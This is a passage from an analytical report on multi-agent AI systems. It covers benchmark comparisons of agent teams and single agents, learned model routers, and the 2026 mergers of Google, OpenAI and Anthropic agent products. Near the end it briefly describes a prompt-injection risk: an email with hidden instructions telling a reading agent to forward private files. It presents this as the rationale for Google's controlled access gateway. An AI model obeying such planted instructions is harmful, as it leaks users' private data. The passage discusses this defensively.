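- In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs three sub-agents for up to five rounds.
- In a decentralised team, three agents debate their answers for three rounds.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its sub-agents can also send messages to each other.

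Each design had the same tools and task prompts. The models were three sizes of GPT-5, three Gemini models from 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. Anthropic retired Sonnet 3.7 before the revision, so tests on the two new benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, covered only the other eight models. In the main tests, every agent in a team ran on the same model.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Centralised team | Best team |
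|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 35% | 63% | 63% (centralised) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 32% | 32% | 35% (decentralised) |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 63% | 62% | 66% (decentralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in software | 52% | 51% | 51% (hybrid) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% (independent) |
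| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 35% (hybrid) |

The centralised team outperformed a single agent on Finance Agent by 80.8% in relative terms. The largest loss was 70%, for independent teams on PlanCraft, where 17% of attempts succeeded. Across all six benchmarks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average.

The agents' records show why the two results differ so much. To make a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into the crafting grid and made the wall. An orchestrator assigned one sub-agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two jobs were almost pointless, because the recipe took one quick search and every agent could already see the inventory. In Finance Agent, by contrast, one sub-agent could study news and regulation while another read company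 filings and a third assessed the effects on the business.

Kim and colleagues state that they gave each design the same number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per trial. Other figures in the paper make this doubtful. A single agent could run at most ten cycles of reasoning and tool use, while a centralised team could run 45, because each of its three sub-agents had three cycles in each of five rounds. Both designs succeeded on about 46% of tasks, but single agents achieved about three times as many successes per token, which implies that centralised teams used about three times as many tokens.

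The gain on Finance Agent may therefore come partly from extra work, and the same may be true of Anthropic's gain. The losses on PlanCraft are more convincing, because the teams did worse despite having more turns.

### Errors, thresholds and team size

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. Both figures are estimates of the extra work caused by failures between agents, based on the tokens in the agents' records, and don't measure how many more answers were wrong. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. Independent teams, for instance, failed 63% of tasks overall, compared with 53% for single agents.

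Checking agents' work still seems to matter. In a centralised team, an orchestrator reads its sub-agents' work before combining it, while an independent team has no such check. Centralised teams failed to use earlier facts at a rate of 8.3%, compared with at least 15.8% for the baseline.

The study's most practical rule is that adding agents helps little once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. The rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark that the revision added, although each used only 20 tasks.

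The statistical evidence for this rule is weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. They fitted an equation to all 260 results, and one of its terms measures whether extra agents help less when the single agent is already good. That term is statistically significant if the results are treated as independent (p = 0.004, where p is the chance of a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect), but not in a stricter calculation that allows for similarities between results from the same benchmark (p = 0.105).

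The paper calls the rule its most robust finding because the term for the single agent's score passes the stricter test. But that term shows only that tasks easy for one agent tend to be easy for teams too. The rule also has exceptions. Debate improved the Workbench score even though single agents had reached 63%, and an orchestrator lowered the Terminal-Bench score even though single agents had reached only 34%.

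The equation explains about 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it. A simpler version with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little. The full equation is better at choosing a design, and identified the best one for 87% of held-out configurations on familiar benchmarks.

It predicted that hybrid teams would do best on BrowseComp-Plus for three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, but they were not the best for any of the three. Teams still helped these models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 36% alone and 50% in a debating team, while GPT-5.2 improved only from 45% to 48%.

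Larger teams need many more turns. Kim and colleagues estimated the number of turns, T, for n agents as

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

This gives about 24 turns for three agents and 69 for six. In tests with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in teams of seven, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's debating teams peaked at a smaller size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building apps together each used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. This measures efficiency rather than app quality, and total token use kept rising as teams grew.

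Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models in one team. With GPT-5 as orchestrator and the much smaller GPT-5 nano as sub-agents, the team scored 19% on BrowseComp-Plus. The reverse arrangement scored 21%, and GPT-5 in every role scored 34%. The two models differ mainly in overall strength, so this test cannot show what a team of specialists would achieve.

Moshkov and colleagues' experiment with mathematical proofs, described earlier, comes closer. Pooling attempts from two differently trained versions of Nemotron worked better than using one version with almost the same computation. The benefit there came from combining models that had learned different things, without an orchestrator dividing a problem between them.

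### One agent with the same thinking budget

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single agent and five kinds of multi-agent team the same limit on thinking tokens. Each question required finding several facts in sequence, such as a film's director, the director's birthplace and the year that town was founded. They used Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini models without web search or other tools.

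In a sequential team, a planner divides the question into steps, a series of agents works through them, and another agent writes the answer. In a debate, two agents answer separately and criticise each other before a third decides. The average accuracy across all models and both sets of questions was as follows:

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
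| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

With only 100 tokens, neither the single agent nor debate had room for useful reasoning. The single agent was clearly ahead at 1,000 tokens, but debate had almost caught up by 5,000. Debate did better in some cases, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder questions, where it scored 47.0% at the 5,000-token limit and the single agent scored 41.9%. Prompting the single agent to consider different interpretations before answering closed most of that gap, raising its score to 45.5%.

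Models often stopped before reaching the token limit, so their actual token use was not perfectly equal. At the 1,000-token limit, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better alone than in a sequential team, even though it used about 260 thinking tokens alone and about 530 in the team.

Tran and Kiela explain their results with a theorem from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent has in its context, and M a message written from C for another agent. Then

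I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the material it summarises. In principle, then, an agent that has all the material can do at least as well as one that has only the summary.

The theorem describes the best possible use of C, but real models may overlook or misread parts of a long context. Tran and Kiela tested this by replacing some of the text with random tokens. The single agent was still ahead when they replaced 30%, but the sequential team did better at 70%, probably because dividing the work into steps helped it separate useful text from random tokens. Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar subject lowered both scores, but the single agent stayed ahead.

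The theorem also assumes that the message contains nothing new. This assumption does not hold for Anthropic's sub-agents, which search the web and bring back facts the lead agent never had. Tran and Kiela's results do not contradict Anthropic's, because a team that collects information has an advantage that a team reasoning about a fixed text lacks.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) also argues for a single agent. If all the agents in a team run on the same model, one copy of the model can play each role in turn. Software changes the copy's instructions at each step, for example from "write the program" to "look for errors", and gives it the same text that the separate agent would have received. The copy should then produce the same outputs, with the same probabilities, as the separate agents would.

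A single copy of a model that takes on each role in turn can also use less computation than several agents. A model stores intermediate results for text it has read, so a single copy can reuse them when its role changes. Separate agents have to process the shared text again unless their software lets them share these results. There is no such saving when the agents have no text in common, as with sub-agents that each read different websites. A single copy also loses the speed advantage of working in parallel.

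### The arithmetic of handoffs

Small error rates add up over a long job. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and failures are independent, the whole job succeeds with probability pⁿ. Five steps at 95% each give

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

Suppose a reviewer catches half of the failures and gets them repaired. Each step then fails 2.5% of the time instead of 5%, and the job succeeds with probability

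0.975⁵ ≈ 0.88

Over 20 steps, the same review raises the chance of success from 36% to 60%.

This applies to a single agent too, since it also has to complete the five steps. A team has the additional risk of losing information between them. If each of the four handoffs between five agents loses something essential 2% of the time, the team's chance of success without review falls to

0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.71

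With the reviewer, the team's success rate rises to about 81%, compared with 77% for a single agent without one. Under these assumptions, the reviewer has to catch about 31% of failures for the team to match an unchecked single agent. But a single agent can also run tests or reread its work. If it caught half of its own failures, it would reach 88% with no handoffs.

In practice, failures often occur together, as when one misunderstanding at the start ruins all five steps. When failures cluster this way, the job succeeds more than 77% of the time. But a reviewer that runs on the same model may repeat the misunderstanding and catch far fewer than half of the failures. A reviewer can also reject correct work, which this calculation leaves out.

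### Orchestrators that learn from experience

In most of these tests, people wrote the orchestrator's instructions. An orchestrator can also learn which models to use, and unlike GPT-5's router, it can choose again at every step.

Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 to direct other models. They work at NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong. Their model, Orchestrator-8B, could call search engines, a code interpreter, models specialised in programming or mathematics, and general models, including GPT-5. It learned by reinforcement learning, as follows:

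1. Orchestrator-8B made several attempts at the same task, with up to 50 turns in each.
2. Software checked each attempt. A wrong answer earned nothing, however cheap it was.
3. A correct attempt earned points for being correct, inexpensive and quick, and for using the tools the user preferred. The user's preferences determined the weight of each part.
4. The software compared each attempt's total reward, R, with the others:

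A = (R − average R) / standard deviation of R

5. Training made the choices in attempts with a positive A more likely and those in attempts with a negative A less likely.

For a user who weights accuracy and cost equally and has no other preferences, the reward for cost in a group of attempts that includes some failures runs from zero for the most expensive attempt to one for the cheapest. A correct attempt earns another point for accuracy, so its total is between one and two. Su and colleagues also varied the available tools and their prices during training so that the model could not just memorise one good combination.

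They tested it on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, and on FRAMES, which requires facts from several sources:

| Model in charge | Could call other models | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No | 35.1% | 74.0% | 30.2 cents |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 21.2% | 57.5% | 17.8 cents |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 30.6% | 68.9% | 27.6 cents |
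| Orchestrator-8B | Yes | 37.1% | 76.3% | 9.2 cents |

All four also had search and a code interpreter. GPT-5 did worse when it could call other models because it gave too much work to the weaker GPT-5 mini. The untrained Qwen3-8B relied heavily on GPT-5 and scored much better, but cost three times as much as Orchestrator-8B. Training therefore taught the small model when an expensive call was worthwhile.

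Orchestrator-8B could use GPT-5 as a tool, so its score does not show that it had more knowledge than GPT-5. When Su and colleagues replaced the models with ones it had not used in training, and GPT-5 was no longer available, its score on Humanity's Last Exam fell to 22.0%, which was still higher than that of any other orchestrator with the same replacements. Its skill at delegation carried over to the new models, but its results depended heavily on the models it directed. These comparisons also changed many tools at once, so they do not show how much the mathematics and programming specialists contributed.

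### When a router keeps choosing the same model

Reinforcement learning can also produce an orchestrator that sends nearly every call to the same model. *SkillOrchestra*, a February 2026 paper from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Salesforce, calls this "routing collapse" and reports that an earlier system, Router-R1, made 98% of its calls to one large model, Llama 3.1 70B, although it could choose from several.

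A likely cause is that a strong model succeeds often early in training, so the router learns to call it more. The router then tries the cheaper models less and gets little data on which questions they could answer.

Router-R1 averaged 41.6% across seven sets of factual questions, compared with 33.8% for sending each question once to the largest model. Router-R1 almost always called the same model, so its advantage probably came from breaking questions up and asking several times, with little contribution from the other models.

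SkillOrchestra replaces this training with a written handbook. It first runs the same task with different models at particular steps. A language model then compares a successful run with a failed one and describes the missing skill, such as checking a set of logical conditions. The handbook records how often each model succeeds at that skill and what the model costs. SkillOrchestra merges skills for which the models perform alike and splits those for which one model's results vary widely.

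At each step, the orchestrator decides what kind of work comes next and which skills it needs. It then picks the model with the highest value of

estimated chance of success − λ × cost

This resembles the router formula given earlier, except that the estimate depends on the current step rather than the whole request. Router-R1 had sent 98% of its calls to one model. With the handbook, that model received 15% of calls, and the average score rose to 47.4% at about three-quarters of the cost.

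On FRAMES, SkillOrchestra scored 84.3% at a total cost of $72.70, while ToolOrchestra, with the same base model, scored 76.3% at $92.70. Gemini 3 Pro as the orchestrator scored 78.9% and cost $1,729.30, about 24 times as much as SkillOrchestra. Building SkillOrchestra's handbook cost about 1/300 as much as training ToolOrchestra.

An experiment on 100 FRAMES tasks isolates the handbook's effect better than these comparisons do. Adding the handbook raised the system's score from 71% to 85% and cut its cost from $122.90 to $9.30. The models stayed the same, so the improvement came from choosing among them more carefully. This is evidence that general models differ enough in their strengths to make the choice worthwhile, though each model need not be a specialist.

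### Two results on ARC-AGI-2

The ARC-AGI tests, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, measure how well a system handles unfamiliar puzzles. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

In February 2026 the developer Johan Land scored 72.9% with software built around GPT-5.2. The software tried many approaches to each puzzle, refined possible answers and combined the results. GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 54.2% without Land's software at its release in December. Extra attempts and a good way to select among them can therefore raise an existing model's score substantially.

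Within days, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think ended Land's lead by reaching 84.6%. Deep Think also explores several solutions in parallel, but as a built-in mode of Gemini. Google has not explained how much of this process the model learned in training and how much depends on software around it. Since both systems considered several solutions, the result does not show that one attempt beats many. Both also relied on general models, so the result reveals little about the value of specialised parts.

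## Separate products are merged into one agent, 2026

In 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each combined a chatbot with tools for longer tasks, either in one app or behind one agent. Google and OpenAI continued to use several models in these products, and Google's new agent can also hand tasks to Anthropic's Claude.

### Google's agent tools become one platform

Google Cloud, which sells computing and software to other organisations, had two main products for AI agents. Developers used Vertex AI to choose models, adapt them to their own data and build agents. Other employees used Agentspace, launched in December 2024, to search their company's information and run agents without writing code.

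Google began to merge these products before 2026. In October 2025 it launched Gemini Enterprise, a subscription that ran on Agentspace. Zonebourse's *Google lance ses abonnements Gemini Entreprise* reports that it cost $30 per user per month, or $21 for a version for smaller firms, and that Google moved Agentspace customers over automatically. In *Introducing Gemini Enterprise*, Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian (2025), argued that the first wave of workplace AI had been "stuck in silos" and could not organise work across a whole company.

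Google then renamed Vertex AI the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform at its Cloud Next conference on 22 April 2026. According to Morange, in *What Google Cloud announced in AI this month*, Google would deliver all Vertex AI services only through the new platform from then on. Forrester's *Google Cloud Next 2026* reports that the platform also absorbed Agentspace, a development kit for programmers, separate monitoring tools, the model registry and about half a dozen other functions.

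Kurian's keynote, *Welcome to Google Cloud Next '26*, describes what a customer gets. Suppose an online shop wants to automate refunds. Its programmers build one agent to check orders and another to make payments. A registry lists both so other teams can find them. Each agent has its own cryptographic ID, and a gateway checks its messages against the company's rules before they reach customer data. A memory service can keep details of a customer's earlier complaints for months. Staff follow the work in an inbox that sorts jobs by whether they need a reply, have failed or are finished.

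Programmers can fix the sequence of steps in advance, so that a payment always follows a check of the order and a manager's approval. In that case, an ordinary program is the orchestrator. They can also let a model decide which agent to call next. This handles unusual requests better but is harder to predict. Kurian presented fixed paths as the way to do critical work such as legal compliance.

The models stayed separate. The Next Web's *Google just launched its agentic enterprise play* reports more than 200 models on the platform. Kurian listed Gemini 3.1 Pro for directing complex work, Nano Banana 2 for images and Lyria 3 for music, alongside Claude. In October Google added OpenAI's models, according to Morange. A company that builds an agent on the platform therefore still has to choose its models or use software that chooses them.

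### From Gemini Spark to the Gemini agent

Google had already tried out the idea of an orchestrating model with developers in December 2025. *Real-World Agent Examples with Gemini 3* (Schmid, McDonald and Dharmadhikari, 2025) described Gemini 3 as designed to be the "core orchestrator" of software that combines several agents. In one example, which picks a location for a new shop, Gemini 3 directs specialised agents that use Google Search, Google Maps and computer code, then turns their findings into a report.

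In May 2026 Google announced Gemini Spark, a personal agent that acts for its user at any hour. In September it extended what Gemini could do in Workspace, Google's office apps, which include Gmail, Docs and Sheets. Someone reading email could now ask for a formatted document or a spreadsheet without opening Docs or Sheets. Daley (2026), in *Less switching, more flow*, called Gemini "an intelligent orchestrator". According to Google Workspace (2026), Gemini cannot open a file that its user cannot open, and it asks the user to confirm a preview before it sends an email or schedules a meeting.

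On 8 October Google went further and announced the Gemini agent, which Kurian (2026) called "a single, universal agent for work" in *Gemini at Work 2026*. It answers questions, does office work, makes images and other media, and writes and runs code. StartupCafe's *Google Cloud lansează un agent Gemini AI pentru muncă* reports that the agent combines chat, tasks and programming, and that other software can reach it through one API. It also works inside the Workspace apps, with the same memory and controls as elsewhere.

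### How the Gemini agent does a job

Google's slogan for the agent, quoted by Li (2026), in *Google Cloud announces 'Gemini agent' as ‘universal agent for work’*, was "give it objectives, not instructions." Infobae gives an example. A user asks for an analysis of last quarter's sales, a list of the fastest-growing products and a presentation for Monday's meeting. From the published descriptions, the job would run roughly like this:

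1. The user states the goal, or accepts one that the software proposes. If a manager emails to ask for slides with the latest project figures, Workspace can recognise the request as a task and offer to pass it to the agent.
2. The agent plans the work. Here it needs the sales figures, a comparison of products, a spreadsheet and a set of slides.
3. It selects a model for each task, from the Gemini family or from Anthropic's Claude models.
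4. If the job is large, it creates temporary sub-agents, which can work in parallel or one after another. One might check the figures and another organise the results.
5. It uses tool calls to reach business software. The figures could come from BigQuery or Snowflake, which store company data, and earlier discussions of them from Slack. The agent can also connect to any server that uses the Model Context Protocol.
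6. It delivers the spreadsheet and slides in the apps where the user already works, and keeps what it has learned for later jobs.

The agent runs on Google's servers, so it can continue for hours or days after the user closes her laptop. She can follow it in a task inbox, which, according to IT Masters Mag, shows its reasoning, the work it has given to sub-agents, the code it has loaded and its progress.

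Users can leave many details out of the goal they give the agent. Vesti.bg's *Google Cloud показа агент на Gemini, който да ни е колега* describes a user who asks for a meeting with "the usual" regional event managers without giving names or addresses. The agent works out who they are from earlier conversations and group chats, checks their calendars and starts arranging a time, including with people outside the company. If it guessed wrong, it would contact the wrong people, so the preview before an email matters more here than when the agent drafts a document.

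### The models and sub-agents underneath

This agent uses both Claude, which Anthropic trained, and Gemini, which Google trained, so it cannot be a single jointly trained model. It is an orchestrator with a router that can make a new choice of model for each task.

The agent picks the model by default, but users can overrule it. IT Masters Mag reports that Google plans to add open models and other companies' private ones. According to Vesti.bg, the aim is to balance quality, accuracy and cost instead of sending every request to the largest model. This is the same trade-off as in the router formula given earlier. Google's position is more awkward than OpenAI's was with GPT-5's router, because Google would be choosing between its own models and competitors'. A router that slightly favoured Gemini would be hard to distinguish from one that correctly judged Gemini to be cheaper. Users can at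 least run the same task on Gemini and a competing model and compare the results.

The agent probably also needs other models to make media, since Gemini 3.5 Flash, for instance, returns only text. An example in Schmid and colleagues' collection gives Gemini 3 Pro an image model, Nano Banana Pro, as a tool. The Gemini agent could use an image model in the same way, or call Gemini Omni for video.

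CBS News' *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code* quotes Kurian describing the sub-agents as "temporary, job-specific agents, each with their own identity". IT Masters Mag adds that the main agent assigns their tasks, sends them messages and coordinates them until the job is done. A separate identity lets a company record what each sub-agent did and control what it may open. The sub-agents could still share the same weights, as copies of one Gemini model, or they could be a mixture of Gemini and Claude.

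Such teams can be expensive, as Anthropic found with its Research feature, and the Gemini agent's jobs can last for days. Google therefore lets companies set spending limits. Wprost's *Gemini pracuje jak kolega z zespołu. Google pokazuje agenta AI dla firm* reports that the agent stops when it reaches a limit.

### Memory and identity

kv.by's *Google представила ИИ-сотрудника* lists four kinds of memory. The examples in the table apply them to the sales presentation.

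| Kind of memory | What it keeps | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Session | The current task, even if it lasts for days | The agent has checked the figures but not yet made the slides |
| Semantic | Facts from documents, people and other agents | The company counts returned goods separately |
| Procedural | Ways of doing a job, including skills the agent has taught itself | How to build the chart this team prefers |
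| Episodic | A history of what the agent has done | It made a similar presentation last quarter |

All four are in the cloud, so a user can start a task on a phone and continue it on a computer. Most of this memory is probably data that the harness stores and adds to a model's context when needed, because otherwise a task would lose it when moving from Gemini to Claude. A better harness can therefore improve a product's long-term memory even if the model has not improved. But the harness has to retrieve the right memory at the right time. If it doesn't retrieve the note on returned goods, the model will write its report without that information.

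The agent can work for one person or a team. A team agent gets its own Workspace account, with an email address, a calendar, file storage and an entry in the company directory. Colleagues can mention it in a chat or email it, and the company's records show its actions under its own name.

Giving a team agent its own account makes it clear which actions were the agent's, but it also complicates permissions. A personal agent has the same access as its user, while a team agent may have access to information that some members of the team don't. If a finance agent has access to salaries, the company has to prevent it from revealing them to colleagues who don't.

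### Kavukcuoglu's account

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief AI architect at Google DeepMind, discussed the change in an interview with his colleague Logan Kilpatrick before the October agent came out. He said Google had wanted to "turn this whole thing into an agent, from a model to an agent" since the launch of Gemini 3, according to Search Engine Journal. Google began with software engineering because so many other tasks depend on it. Some of the work on Gemini 3.6 and 3.7 had started a year or more earlier on parallel tracks, and Google then combined the results in the model.

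These remarks are mostly about training. Kavukcuoglu spoke of learning how to train an agent that can write code with a person, and of bringing an understanding of agents' work "to life in a model". A model trained this way learns to choose tools and to continue through a long task, so less of this has to be built into its harness. The October agent also relies on software to choose between models, run sub-agents and store memories. Google has therefore combined training with software, and a user who sees the agent recover from a mistake cannot tell which of the two made the recovery possible.

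Kilpatrick also asked about Google DeepMind's "architectural innovation". According to Search Engine Journal's paraphrase, Kavukcuoglu was not willing to discuss it yet, which the website took as a hint of unannounced work. Elsewhere in the interview he mentioned "new architectural improvements", so Google had evidently changed something, possibly a more efficient mixture-of-experts layer, a new way to handle long contexts or something more radical. Companies often keep such details from competitors, so his refusal is not evidence that Gemini is a group of specialised models. Kavukcuoglu stressed continuity, saying that Google still relied on deep learning, pre-training and reinforcement learning.

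### Who can use the Gemini agent

TechRadar's *Google reveals Gemini Agents* reports that the October agent launched only in a private preview for some customers. Google planned to offer it next on selected Workspace plans for businesses but gave no prices. Morange lists a preview version for government agencies among the October announcements.

Reports differ on when consumers would get the agent. Sood (2026), in *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work*, found no information about a consumer release, while IT Masters Mag reports that Google would offer it to consumers after businesses. Sundar Pichai said that starting with companies would let Google solve the hardest problems of security, scale and performance first.

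In *Put Gemini to work for you*, Google later announced a free update with related features for consumers in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India. The update uses a new model called Gemini 4 Hydrogen. In the main example, a user asks for a car service early on a Friday. Gemini calls two dealerships at once, waits on hold, finds a time when he is free and adds the appointment to his calendar. It can also make purchases within a spending limit he sets. The simultaneous calls show that Gemini can run parts of a task in parallel, possibly by using two copies of one model. It is unclear how much software this assistant shares with the workplace agent.

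Shopify, PayPal and the clothing company On tried early versions of the workplace agent. Their participation shows that large companies were interested, but customers who help a supplier test its product are not independent judges. To show that the sub-agents and model selection help, researchers would have to compare the full agent with a single Gemini model that has the same tools, memory and token budget. A high success rate alone would not be enough, and outside researchers cannot easily run the comparison while Google decides who has access.

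### ChatGPT, Work and Codex

OpenAI instead began merging its products at the app level. In July 2026 it put ChatGPT, its Work mode for longer tasks and the coding agent Codex into one desktop app. The Wall Street Journal had reported in March that OpenAI planned a desktop "superapp" to simplify its range of products.

OpenAI also ended Atlas, the web browser it had released in October 2025. Atlas put ChatGPT in a panel beside each web page and had a mode in which the assistant clicked and typed for the user. OpenAI could keep that ability without Atlas, because a model can use a browser as a tool from within another product.

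OpenAI still tuned its Sol models separately for Chat in the merged app. A subscriber who switched between Chat and Work in the same window could get answers from different versions of a model, even with the same model name selected in both.

That division may not last. In November OpenAI told users by email that it planned to bring Work's abilities into ordinary chats, as TechCrunch first reported. According to Business Today's *OpenAI plans to bring ChatGPT’s Work capabilities into regular chat*, users would be able to add files and plugins to a chat and ask ChatGPT to build a website, make a presentation or carry out tasks on the web. They could check and correct the work in progress. A limited group would try the new design first, and OpenAI gave no date for a wider release. Codex would stay separate within the desktop app.

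OpenAI could build the combined chat with a single version of the model that is good at both conversation and long tasks, or it could keep the two versions and use software to detect when a chat has turned into work. The second approach would bring back a router, a few months after OpenAI stopped switching subscribers automatically from Instant to Thinking. A misjudgement could also have worse consequences than it did with GPT-5. If someone asks for "a quick page about our bike shop", a chat model might write three paragraphs, while a work model might spend twenty minutes building a website.

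OpenAI also planned to merge the usage limits. From December, use of ChatGPT and Codex would count towards one allowance, measured in tokens, on the Plus, Pro and Business plans. More advanced models and harder tasks would generally use more of it, and Instant chat would use none. Users could put their whole allowance towards either product, but a long programming job in the morning might leave less for a presentation in the afternoon. The shared limit also makes a hidden choice of model more important, because the same request could use none of the allowance or a lot of it, depending on how ChatGPT handled it.

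### Claude Code and Cowork

Anthropic's product merger started with Claude Code, a programming tool it introduced in February 2025. Developers run it from the command line. Claude reads the files in a project, edits them, runs tests and uses the results to decide what to do next. The harness carries out Claude's commands and can ask the developer for permission before risky ones.

Much office work, such as turning a folder of receipts into a spreadsheet, can be done like programming, in a cycle of reading files, writing files and checking the result. In January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, which offered Claude Code's approach to people who don't program. The user gives Claude access to a folder and describes the result she wants.

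In September, Anthropic brought Claude's chat and Cowork together on one screen, according to Business Today. Anthropic already used the same general Claude models for conversation, programming and office tasks. The products differed mainly in their harnesses, which determined the files and tools Claude could reach, its starting instructions, and how long it could work before it had to return to the user. Anthropic could therefore join the products without training a new model, which makes Claude the clearest example of a general model that existed before its products were merged.

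### Copilot, Muse and Dots

Microsoft uses the name Copilot for assistants in Windows, its office apps and its programming tools, but they do not all work the same way. It has published most about orchestration in Copilot Studio, its software for building custom agents. With the "generative orchestration" option, a model reads the user's message and short descriptions of the available tools, information sources and other agents, then decides which to use and in what order. A badly written description can make it choose the wrong tool. The documentation covers agents that customers build and doesn't show how Microsoft's own assistants divide their work. Wprost lists a newer Microsoft agent, Autopilot, as a competitor to Google's agent.

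Meta and OpenAI released personal agents in September 2026. CBS News describes Meta's Muse as a personal assistant with millions of downloads, and OpenAI's Dots as an "AI helper" for ChatGPT Pro and Business Premium subscribers. TechRadar groups both with the Gemini agent because users can give them a goal without explaining every step. The grouping reflects what the agents do for users, not which models they run on. Meta also uses the name Muse for a family of models, including Muse Spark, so the name doesn't identify which model the app uses.

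The five main mergers joined different things:

| Merger | What the company joined | What stayed separate | Evidence about the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, April | Tools for building, running and monitoring agents | More than 200 models | Customers choose among them |
| ChatGPT desktop app, July | App | Chat, Work and Codex | Chat has its own tuned versions |
| Claude chat and Cowork, September | Screen | Not specified | General Claude models in both |
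| Gemini agent, October | Chat, tasks, programming, memory, API | Gemini and Claude models | A router chooses for each task |
| ChatGPT Chat and Work, planned in November | Chat and longer tasks | Codex | Not announced |

### Commercial reasons for the mergers

Developers have good business reasons to merge products even if their models stay the same. Customers have less to learn with one app, and business customers with one subscription have only one contract to sign. The Next Web reports that Kurian used his April keynote to contrast Google with competitors who were "handing you the pieces". In TechTarget's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform adds 'connective tissue' to Vertex AI*, Matthew Flug, an analyst at the research firm IDC, said that no other company had Google's combination of AI chips, tools for building agents and an AI app for employees.

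Offering a choice of models also fits this explanation. After the April conference, the consultancy Bain argued that buyers want a choice of models and specialised agents but do not want a separate control system for each. Google's platform offers that choice under one control system. Google can keep customers who prefer Claude because they still use its accounts, security checks and computers. Offering Claude inside the Gemini agent suggests that Google's main aim was not to show that Gemini could do everything.

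Google's published figures show strong demand but do not show that the mergers caused it. Kurian reported that paying monthly users of Gemini Enterprise grew by 40% in the first quarter of 2026, before the April merger. In October Google said that almost 90% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, used Gemini Enterprise. That figure might include companies that had given the product to only one department.

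Control of customers' data may matter more than the number of apps. An agent that prepares a sales presentation needs access to email, files and calendars, and Google already holds these for Workspace customers. In November Google announced that from 1 February 2027 AI agents would have to reach Workspace through Google's Model Context Protocol servers or its command-line tool, according to Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026). Ordinary software could keep using the older interfaces. Outside agents would need their own IDs and have usage quotas, and Google planned to link billing to these quotas from April 2027.

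Google gave a strong security argument for the rule. An agent that reads email can encounter a message with hidden instructions to forward private files. With a controlled connection, Google can check each request against the company's policies, ask the user to confirm before an email is sent, and cut off an agent that misbehaves. But the same connection gives Google influence over the cost and reach of competing agents on Workspace. The security benefit would exist even if Google's only motive were competition.

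### Mergers as steps towards general systems

The mergers can also be steps towards more general AI systems, because selling a single agent gives a company a commercial reason to broaden what its models can do. A user may ask the agent for a legal summary, then a chart, then a computer program. The company therefore needs a model that can at least understand all three requests and delegate the ones it cannot carry out.

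Developers can then use what they learn from the product to improve the models. Kavukcuoglu said that the work around Gemini 3.5 had taught Google how people actually work with agents, and that Google then had to bring those lessons into a model. Pichai had given a similar reason in 2024 for moving the Gemini app team into Google DeepMind. A merged product makes this learning easier because it exposes failures between tasks, such as a correct spreadsheet that turns into a misleading slide. Separate products might never record that mistake because each handles only part of the job.

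Companies can merge products without changing what the models can do. Google's renaming of Vertex AI, for example, made no model more capable. A company gives better evidence of a more general model when it retires a specialised one because the general model has taken over its work. OpenAI reported a step of this kind in March 2026, when GPT-5.4 incorporated the programming abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex. It later moved back towards specialised models by deciding to tune separate versions for Chat and Work, even as the products moved into the same app.

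Google's 2026 announcements show how general and specialised AI can coexist. In April, Thomas (2026) wrote in *Enabling the agentic enterprise* that companies were "moving past the era of one-size-fits-all AI" and needed agents specialised for particular roles. In October, Kurian promoted a single universal agent, but the announcement also included tools, skills and knowledge for financial and legal teams. An employee addresses one general agent, which can call on specialised help. This is close to the arrangement Drexler recommended in 2025.
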